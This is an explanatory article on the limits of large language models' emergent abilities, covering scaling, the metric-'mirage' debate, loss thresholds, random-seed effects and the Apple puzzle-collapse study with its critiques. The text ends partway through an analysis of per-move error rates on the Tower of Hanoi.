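# Limits of language models' emergent abilities, and whether those abilities amount to cognition

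## What do "emergent", "upper limit" and "cognition" mean for a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. These models translate, write working programs and solve mathematical problems, although nobody wrote rules for those tasks. Researchers disagree about how far such abilities reach and whether they amount to cognition. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it is about words, because "emergent" has two common meanings and a "limit" may apply to one test, a few models or every model of a given design.

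### Predicting the next token

Before an LLM processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that keeps "beautiful" whole and splits the city name "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), and everything the network does after that is arithmetic on vectors.

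The training task rests on a simple identity. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$P(\text{text})=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The model estimates the factors on the right by assigning a probability to every token that might follow a given stretch of text. The text itself contains the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how to adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that training can change, to reduce the penalty. Training repeats this over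 an enormous amount of text (two trillion tokens for Meta's Llama-2). To generate text, software picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

"Scale" refers to the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the amount of computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. The largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, the largest openly downloadable frontier model in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Models get smoothly better at predicting text as scale grows, and researchers can forecast the improvement with formulas known as scaling laws. Accuracy on a particular task, such as adding two numbers, improves much less regularly.

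### Layers and attention

Most LLMs are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and then a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately.

Attention is a weighted average. At position $i$, the layer computes a query vector $q_i$, and at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The match between query and key determines how much of each value flows into position $i$:

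$$a_i=\sum_{j\le i}w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and dividing the scores by its square root keeps them in a range where training is stable. The sum excludes positions after $i$ because the model must predict the next token without seeing it. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, so one can link a verb to its subject while another links a pronoun to a name.

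The weights always add up to one, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. If one earlier token has a score of 2 and two others have scores of 0, the first gets 79% of the weight. If a hundred others have scores of 0, it gets 7%. Irrelevant material can therefore dilute a relevant item without erasing it. Training can produce much larger differences between scores, so this example doesn't show what happens in long texts in general.

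The number of layers is also fixed. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve, and a token passes through all twelve however hard the question is. One pass through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it contains a limited number of steps that can build on one another.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, about a thousand for the small GPT-2 and a million for some recent models. How well a model uses a fact can depend on whether the fact is in the context window or stored in the model's parameters. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a well-known example, the "reversal curse". Models that learned the name of a celebrity's parent in training often fail to name the celebrity when asked who that parent's child is. When the relationship is stated in the context window, models reverse it without difficulty.

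### Examples in the prompt, and written steps

A trained model can pick up a task from the prompt alone, which is called in-context learning. If the prompt lists three countries with their capitals and then names a fourth country, the most likely next token is that country's capital. The examples change the vectors that attention draws on but not the model's parameters, so the effect ends once the examples leave the context. Wei and Bommasani stress in Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) that many tasks can be phrased as next-word prediction. For example, a translation request can be written as "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is ...".

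Chain of thought is the practice of having the model write out intermediate steps before its answer. This works around the fixed stack of layers because each written token goes back into the input and the whole stack runs again, so each pass can use results from earlier ones. Among models from 2022, writing out steps lowered accuracy on a benchmark of grade-school word problems for those trained with less than about 10²² FLOPs and raised it substantially for those trained with more.

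Since 2024 developers have also trained models specifically to produce long chains of thought. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a further training stage for these reasoning models, which typically combines worked examples of reasoning with rewards for answers that a program can check, mostly in formal fields such as mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues, whose experiment the paper cites, raised scores on hard mathematics and science problems by allowing the same model more tokens before it had to answer.

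Most people now use an LLM through a harness, which is software that surrounds the model and writes prompts, calls tools and stores notes. When a model is tested with a code interpreter, the score measures what the model and the interpreter can do together.

### Two senses of "emergent"

The older sense of "emergent" comes from the study of complex systems, where a property of the whole is emergent if it is hard to foresee from the parts. The usual example is an ant colony's behaviour. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes every ability of a neural network as emergent in this sense, because programmers specify the network's structure and learning algorithm but not that apples grow on trees or how to add.

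The newer sense concerns scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. The rest of the paper narrows this definition, which would otherwise include gradual improvement, to abilities on which performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then climbs well above it, in a way that the smaller models' results did not predict. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps are real or come from how the tests are scored.

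The two senses are easy to confuse because the same abilities often satisfy both. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei describes emergent abilities as hard to extrapolate and lists as another notable feature that the trainer never explicitly specified them. But an ability that nobody trained for may grow gradually, and it is then emergent only in the older sense. Since 2022, it has also become less true that nobody trained for these abilities. When developers reward a model for thousands of correct algebra solutions, its skill at algebra is a training target, even if one views the particular methods it has learned differently.

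The older sense of "emergent" matters more for the question of limits, because we can measure where an ability stops whether it appeared suddenly or gradually.

### Three kinds of ceiling

A ceiling is a level that performance does not pass, and the first thing to ask about one is what it belongs to.

An upper limit on a model's score may come from the test. For example, a test of adding two three-digit numbers has 810,000 possible sums. A model that gets them all right scores 100%, and so does any better model that comes later. Scores level off there because the test has no harder questions. Finding out whether the model can add ten-digit numbers requires a harder test.

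An apparent upper limit may apply only to the models tested. In 2023, Momennejad and colleagues tested several LLMs on finding routes, shortcuts and detours through places described in text. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, failed systematically, as did the others. They proposed routes that did not exist and got caught in loops. These failures occurred in particular models with particular prompts, so we can't draw conclusions from them about a model with different training.

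An upper limit may also belong to an architecture. Following a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long list of swaps is easy if one can update its position after each swap. A transformer that must answer at once has a fixed number of layers, however long the list is, so it cannot follow the ball through a long enough list. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), whose theoretical results Millière and Rathkopf summarise, showed that transformers cannot solve many sequential reasoning problems of this general type in a single forward pass, however much training data they have. This limit applies to a single pass. In the same theoretical work, each additional token that the model writes before answering extends what it can compute. The limit therefore does not automatically apply to a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers.

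Most published "limits of LLMs" are of the second kind, and people often quote them as if they were of the third.

### Ability and test performance

Psychologists distinguish competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A system can fail a test for reasons other than a lack of capacity, though that is the simplest explanation.

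The model may have lacked the context it needed to interpret the task. Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man by the cabinets holds are rusty". Lampinen then pointed out that the human participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the human participants had been tested on.

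The answer format can also hide an ability. Researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it to answer "1" or "2" to show which of two sentences is better English, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argued that the probabilities are the natural place to look for competence, since a model may contain the relevant information without producing it when asked about language.

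Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how large this effect is and which models it affects most. They tested 13 open models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on a more and a less demanding version of each task. For grammar and word prediction, the more demanding version was an explicit question and the less demanding one was a direct reading of the model's probabilities. For number patterns and trick questions (a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more, what does the coat cost?), the more demanding version required a free answer and the less demanding one was a choice among fixed options. Models generally scored lower on the more demanding version, and the gap was smaller for larger models. This link between gap and size was statistically significant for grammar, word prediction and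 number patterns, but not for the trick questions, and the Pythia family mostly did not follow the pattern. On grammar, the Pythia and OLMo models scored barely above chance (50%) when asked explicitly, and did better when the researchers compared probabilities.

The model size at which an ability "appears" therefore depends partly on how it is tested. Hu and Frank drew this connection to emergence themselves. They also found that less demanding tests revealed abilities earlier in snapshots of one 7-billion-parameter model taken during its training. They tested only base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so the gap is probably smaller for a current chatbot, though one cannot tell from their data how much smaller.

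A third obstacle is too little computation before the answer. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can run part of its network repeatedly before it produces a word. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With the same parameters and the same sentence, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

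This reasoning can be abused to blame every failure on the test. As a reasonable safeguard, Millière and Rathkopf's account requires that an auxiliary demand lower performance and be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Judging sentences aloud, for example, is separable from tracking grammar. The excuse is much weaker when a model fails at multi-step reasoning because it loses track of intermediate results, since keeping track of them may be part of the reasoning.

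High scores can also mislead. *Language Models as Models of Language (2024)* points out that a model may reach high accuracy on grammar tests through shallow shortcuts that happen to work on the test items. A single score, high or low, is therefore weak evidence unless the study has ruled out other explanations.

### Cognition

As a working definition, cognition means the processes by which a system represents, remembers, reasons and decides. Whether any experience accompanies those processes is a separate question, about consciousness. The word "processes" matters because different processes can produce the same test score. A system that had memorised a giant table of sums could do as well on a three-digit addition test as one that used a general method, but only the general method would work on sums missing from the table. Millière and Rathkopf add that a general method can count as real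 competence at addition even if it differs from the human one. People disagree about how closely a process must resemble human thought to count as cognition, but on any of the usual views, a test score is only evidence about the process inside the model.

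## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 in a range of sizes and tested each size on arithmetic, with a few solved sums in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) reported that the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, got 80.2% of three-digit additions right. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli and colleagues, 2022) described how accuracy stayed at about 1% or less up to 6 billion parameters, then rose steeply to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

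Wei and colleagues turned such cases into a general claim in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They listed three-digit addition as emerging at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit addition at 175 billion. They found similar curves for unscrambling words, for answering questions in Persian, and for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Their main examples came from five families of models, so the pattern was not limited to GPT-3. If the claim is right, testing today's models is little help in predicting what the next, larger ones will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues saw this as a serious problem for safety testing.

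But the addition example doesn't show how sudden the rise from 8% to 80% was, because OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap in size.

### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the answers. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is then

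$$\underbrace{p\times p\times\dots\times p}_{L\ \text{times}}=p^L$$

The expected number of wrong tokens, by contrast, is $L(1-p)$, which falls in a straight line as $p$ rises. With five tokens, the two measures look like this:

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

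Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points to the exact-match score, while the same increase from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. The slope of the curve is $Lp^{L-1}$, so one more percentage point of $p$ adds about 0.3 points at $p=0.5$ and about 4 at $p=0.95$.

To bring in model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed a scaling law in which the loss, meaning the average penalty per token, falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$. Since the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability, this gives

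$$p=\exp\!\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right),\qquad \text{accuracy}\approx\exp\!\left(-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. Everything here changes smoothly. But on the usual graph, with model size on a logarithmic scale, accuracy on long answers stays near zero and then shoots up. Nothing special happens inside the model at that point.

The independence assumption is false, as they acknowledge. One missed carry, for example, can spoil several digits. But the argument needs only a rough approximation, and we can try it on GPT-3. The models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters had accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit sums. If we treat each sum as three independent digits (GPT-3's tokenizer does not cut numbers so neatly), these correspond to getting each digit right 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. Going from 6 to 13 billion parameters is a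 little over one doubling, and going from 13 to 175 billion is almost four. On this crude calculation, per-digit accuracy rose by about 19 points per doubling before 13 billion parameters and about 13 points per doubling afterwards, so it improved no faster during the jump from 8% to 80% than before it.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a proper version of this test on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers but changed the scoring from exact match to token edit distance, which is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. Under the new scoring, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. They also generated more test questions, because a hundred are too few to reliably distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero. With enough questions, even the smallest model scored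 above chance on exact match, although the curve had looked flat at that size.

Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in a different way. The usual scoring gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise. A model that raises the right option from 10% to 30% gains no credit if a wrong option still has 35%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the abilities Wei had labelled as emergent in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 tests, appeared under either multiple-choice or exact-match scoring. This figure would mean more if we knew what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two scores. They also rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, a squared error on the probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. They could also create jumps by changing the scoring. A small network's ability to classify handwritten digits improved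 smoothly with size, but seemed to appear suddenly when they counted a success only if the network classified every digit in a set correctly.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He and his co-authors made a more careful claim in their paper, and it is the one their evidence supports. They wrote that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that language models may still have emergent abilities.

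### Does a smoother score settle the matter?

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Their 2022 paper showed that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even among small models whose accuracy stayed flat. They still thought that a lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a label. The threshold in multiple-choice scoring is a reasonable explanation for those jumps. But they also pointed out that a smooth loss curve can't be used to predict the model size at which accuracy will rise sharply, and rescoring old results doesn't solve that problem.

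Which score matters also depends on what people need. Someone adding up invoices needs the right total, and four correct digits out of five are not much use. The ReFORM Reading Group (2026), in slides for a discussion of the mirage paper at Stanford, doubted that many of the abilities we care about are smooth functions of per-token probabilities. If they are not, a gradual improvement inside the model can still produce a sudden improvement in what people can do with it. Calling that a mirage seems odd, though saying that a model suddenly became more useful is a weaker claim than saying that the model itself changed suddenly.

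Some jumps remain even when performance is scored differently. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, where performance still rises abruptly. Researchers who trained their own models provide more systematic evidence.

### Thresholds in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, suspected that model size was the wrong variable to plot abilities against, because a small model trained on a lot of text can predict text better than a large one trained on little. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, with the same mixture of text, tokenizer and architecture, and tested snapshots from each run on twelve English and Chinese benchmarks. They also trained 28 smaller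 models on varying amounts of text. Models with the same loss, a measure of error in predicting text, got about the same scores, whatever their size.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On these, all three large models performed no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. At a loss of 2.2, a model gives the actual next token a probability of about 11% on average (geometric mean).

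Du and colleagues then checked whether the scoring was responsible. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed at chance and then rose at the same threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but this turned out to be less impressive than it sounds. With four options, the Brier score for one question is

$$B=\sum_{j=1}^{4}(y_j-\hat y_j)^2$$

where $\hat y_j$ is the probability the model gives to option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it isn't, for an average of 1.5. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. Moving from the first habit to the second halves the error without the model learning a single answer. Du and colleagues found that the Brier score got no better than 0.75 before the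 threshold. A smooth Brier curve can therefore reflect less overconfidence and no new knowledge, which is a reason not to lean too heavily on the LaMDA result.

Scores climb gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss falls below this threshold of 2.2. The threshold does not correspond to a fixed model size. Meta's LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with a thirteenth of the parameters and less training computation. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports accuracies of 98.5% to 100% on simple addition for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, none of which had special training in arithmetic after the initial stage. The questions were not identical to OpenAI's, but the apparent need for well over 13 billion parameters to do addition was evidently specific to GPT-3 and how OpenAI trained it. Wei and colleagues had warned that better data could lower the scale at which an ability appears.

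The number 2.2 has no special significance either. Loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text, so the threshold doesn't carry over to another family of models. The relationship between loss and ability is also a correlation, and Berti and colleagues conclude that it can disappear completely when the test material differs enough from the training text.

### The same model trained again

A model's parameters start as random numbers, and its training text arrives in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Training a large model is expensive, so researchers usually train only one model of each size. Each point on a typical scaling curve therefore comes from a single seed, and another seed might have given a different result.

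Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. As the models got bigger, the share of successful runs increased gradually, but the most common score jumped.

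Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one model size and 70% at the next, and successful runs score 90% while the others score zero. The average score rises from 27% to 63%. If a laboratory trains one model of each size, the most likely result is a score of zero for the smaller model and 90% for the larger one. The laboratory may then conclude that the increase in size produced the ability.

These two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any one token of the answer, so the metric does not explain them. Individual models either had the method or lacked it, and size mostly changed the probability of finding it. Successful runs first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. The size at which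 an ability appears in a single series of models can therefore be much larger than the smallest size capable of it.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Training dozens of them from scratch would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two small Qwen2.5 models, randomly reset part of the last layers, and retrained each with 80 seeds on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups, while the 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around chance or better. The lower group of small models scored close to zero, far worse than guessing among four options, because they didn't give valid multiple-choice answers. So a large part of this "jump" is learning the answer format, and Hu and Frank found that this kind of obstacle affects small models most.

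The same randomness shows up within a training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. Some abilities appeared abruptly when the model learned the attention pattern the task needed, and the timing differed between seeds. This fits the idea that, at least in small models, some jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

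*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) summarises another explanation for so-called emergent abilities. According to this explanation, they appear because larger models are predictably better at using examples in the prompt, and because instruction tuning makes models better at following instructions.

### Can anyone predict a jump?

If the underlying improvement is smooth, it should in principle be possible to forecast when an ability will appear, but this has been difficult in practice. Schaeffer returned to the problem with other colleagues in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). For multiple-choice tests, as Berti and colleagues summarise the result, each step in converting probabilities to accuracy weakens the link with scale. Accuracy depends on how the model divides its probability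 among the wrong options as well as on the probability of the right one, and ordinary scaling laws don't describe that division.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which is called finetuning, and found that the ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would. By varying the amount of finetuning, they could fit a curve that predicts where the ability will emerge without it. On four benchmarks where larger models had already shown a jump, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. This is useful but doesn't reach very far ahead, since the step from the 13-billion-parameter to the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 involved about thirteen times as much computation.

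Forecasts can also use a model's internals. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. For example, if "Lei" was followed by "den" earlier, the model predicts "den" the next time "Lei" comes up. Induction relies on an attention head that looks one position back, and this head forms first. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, so a forecast based only on size and settings would have predicted the same time for all of them. The order in which they formed the head matched the order in which they acquired induction almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). The head typically formed 975 training steps before the model acquired induction, or about 15% of training.

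The warning sign can mislead. Howe also built an artificial language in which looking one position back is useful in itself. With that language, the head gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction could not develop. A stricter rule that combined several signs gave no false alarms. This is a preprint by a single author, and the method requires knowing which internal mechanism comes before the ability, which nobody knows for most of the abilities on Wei's list.

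### What a growth curve says about limits and cognition

Chance-level scores on a task, even across many model sizes, are poor evidence that larger models will fail too. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored no better than chance when it got one example in the prompt, even at 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's left-to-right architecture or its training objective might be the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that could use context on both sides. Google's PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion parameters with the same left-to-right design, so the limit was in the models tested rather than in the architecture. Still, chance-level scores are no reason to predict a jump, and on some tasks scores may never rise.

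An average score may also stay flat because changes within it cancel out. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis of 56 models in which scores on hard questions first fell and then rose with scale, while scores on easy questions did the opposite. The combined score barely moved until one trend outweighed the other.

The formula $p^L$ also matters for judging the apparent limits of large models. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested recent consumer models on addition and found that accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most of the models made a noticeable number of errors by 20 digits. But a model that gets each digit right 99% of the time will get a 20-digit answer right only 82% of the time, and a 100-digit answer 37% of the time. A decline with length therefore shows that a model's method breaks down at some point only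 if accuracy falls faster than $p^L$ predicts.

The curve is even weaker evidence about cognition. Any skill that requires several correct tokens in a row can appear to jump under exact-match scoring, whether the model uses a general method or has memorised the answers. A general method can also become reliable gradually. Similarly, Berti and colleagues consider an abrupt curve neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence as complexity science defines it.

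The pattern of a model's errors can be more informative. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one based only on word order, and the test sentences showed which rule a model had learned. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule for English and applied it without exception.

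## Do models fail completely once a problem is complex enough?

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which raises their scores on hard mathematics. To test how far this benefit extends, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI puzzles of increasing size (*The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). Scores fell as the puzzles grew, reaching zero beyond a certain size. The researchers called this a collapse and suggested that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Critics replied the same month that the test was at fault.

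### Four puzzles that come in any size

The Apple team turned to puzzles because results on mathematics exams were hard to interpret. On the MATH-500 problem set, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models when both could use the same number of tokens. Reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and further ahead on the 2025 exam. This could be because reasoning helps more on harder problems. But people found the 2025 exam easier than the 2024 one, while models did worse on it, so some of the 2024 questions may have been in the models' training data. Researchers can make a puzzle as large as they like without changing its rules.

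The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and $n$ disks of different sizes, all on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to bring the whole stack to the third peg. To free the largest disk, the player must first move the other $n-1$ disks out of the way, and must later move them back on top of it. If $M_n$ is the smallest number of moves for $n$ disks, then

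$$M_n=2M_{n-1}+1,\quad M_1=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M_n=2^n-1$$

Each extra disk roughly doubles the work. Seven disks take 127 moves and ten take 1,023.

The number of moves grows more slowly in the other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves, or 24 with four checkers of each colour. In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Three pairs need 11 crossings. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a given order, and the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

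Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator replayed each answer move by move, and one illegal move meant failure, but the solution did not have to be the shortest. Most of the experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model) with DeepSeek-V3 (the ordinary model it is based on). The experiments included OpenAI's o3-mini only where the final answers were all that mattered, since OpenAI hides its models' reasoning.

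### Where the scores fell to zero

Shojaee and colleagues found that on small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero, though the reasoning models' scores fell to zero at a slightly larger puzzle size.

The size at which this happened varied widely between puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, and began to fail at around eight. On River Crossing, it failed with three pairs, although the solution has only 11 moves, and made its first mistake as early as the fourth move.

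Models also wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but when accuracy approached zero they began to write less, even though most had plenty of tokens left. The drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the correct solution early in its written reasoning and then went on to explore wrong alternatives. On medium-sized puzzles, it made wrong attempts before finding the correct solution. On large ones, its reasoning contained no correct solution.

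In a further experiment, the Apple team put an algorithm for solving the puzzle into the prompt. Models still failed at about the same sizes as before on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, although carrying out a known method ought to be easier than finding one. The Tower of Hanoi result is good evidence that models have trouble executing the algorithm, because the recursive algorithm determines every move. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence, because the algorithm in that prompt is a trial-and-error search that tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. It does not specify which moves to make, and following it faithfully can take many more steps than the solution.

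### The objections and Apple's answers

The most widely discussed reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which was written by Claude Opus, according to Alex Lawsen. Lawsen argued that the Tower of Hanoi results partly reflected a limit on output length. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, but only 64,000 were available. The original experiments included puzzles that exceeded this limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed all cases with more than 12 disks from the revised version of their paper.

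The removal doesn't affect the main finding. Solving the puzzle with eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen conceded that most models failed well before they could have reached any output limit. He suggested instead that models stop early to keep their answers short, and cited a replication on Twitter in which one wrote "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This may explain some failures and might help explain the drop in reasoning tokens. But stopping early doesn't explain illegal moves, and in Apple's data, the first wrong move with eight disks typically came after only 40 to 50 moves.

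Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was correct. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, so the test counted models as wrong for not solving it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up on the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues now restrict their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They point out that most models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable, so the error added failures but did not cause the collapse.

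Blocks World had a smaller problem. Lawsen quoted a prompt that required the minimum sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest sequence is much harder than finding one that works. The prompt in Apple's revised paper requires only a sequence of moves.

One objection concerned the answer format. Lawsen asked several models for a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reported that the models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he said he had run too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one is little evidence that a model can reason through the steps. A correct program does show that a model can state the method, which Apple's test could not show. But Apple's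 test came closer to measuring whether a model can carry out the method without mistakes, which is a separate ability, just as someone who knows the rules of long division can still get an answer wrong.

### How much can small errors explain?

Lawsen also raised the compounding of errors, the effect that can make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake with probability

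$$P(n)=p^{\,2^n-1}$$

| Disks | Moves | Flawless at 99% per move | Flawless at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% |

Each added disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the probability of solving the puzzle. A chance of 88% becomes 77%, then 60%, then 36%. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model is as reliable on the last move as on the first.

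Some of Apple's results fit this pattern well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and none of the nine-disk ones. Under this pattern, the success rate at nine disks would be 18.2% squared, or about 3%. At that rate, 25 attempts would produce roughly one success on average, and they would produce none more than 40% of the time, so the zero score doesn't require anything special to have happened at nine disks.

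Other results don't fit a constant error rate. If Claude typically makes its first mistake on an eight-disk puzzle after 40 to 50 moves, its error rate is about 2% per move. At that rate it would solve only about half of the five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. Its error rate must therefore have been higher on larger puzzles, even at the start of the solution. A constant error rate would also put the first mistake at about the same move with ten disks as with twelve, but it came after about 100 moves with ten and before move 50 with twelve.

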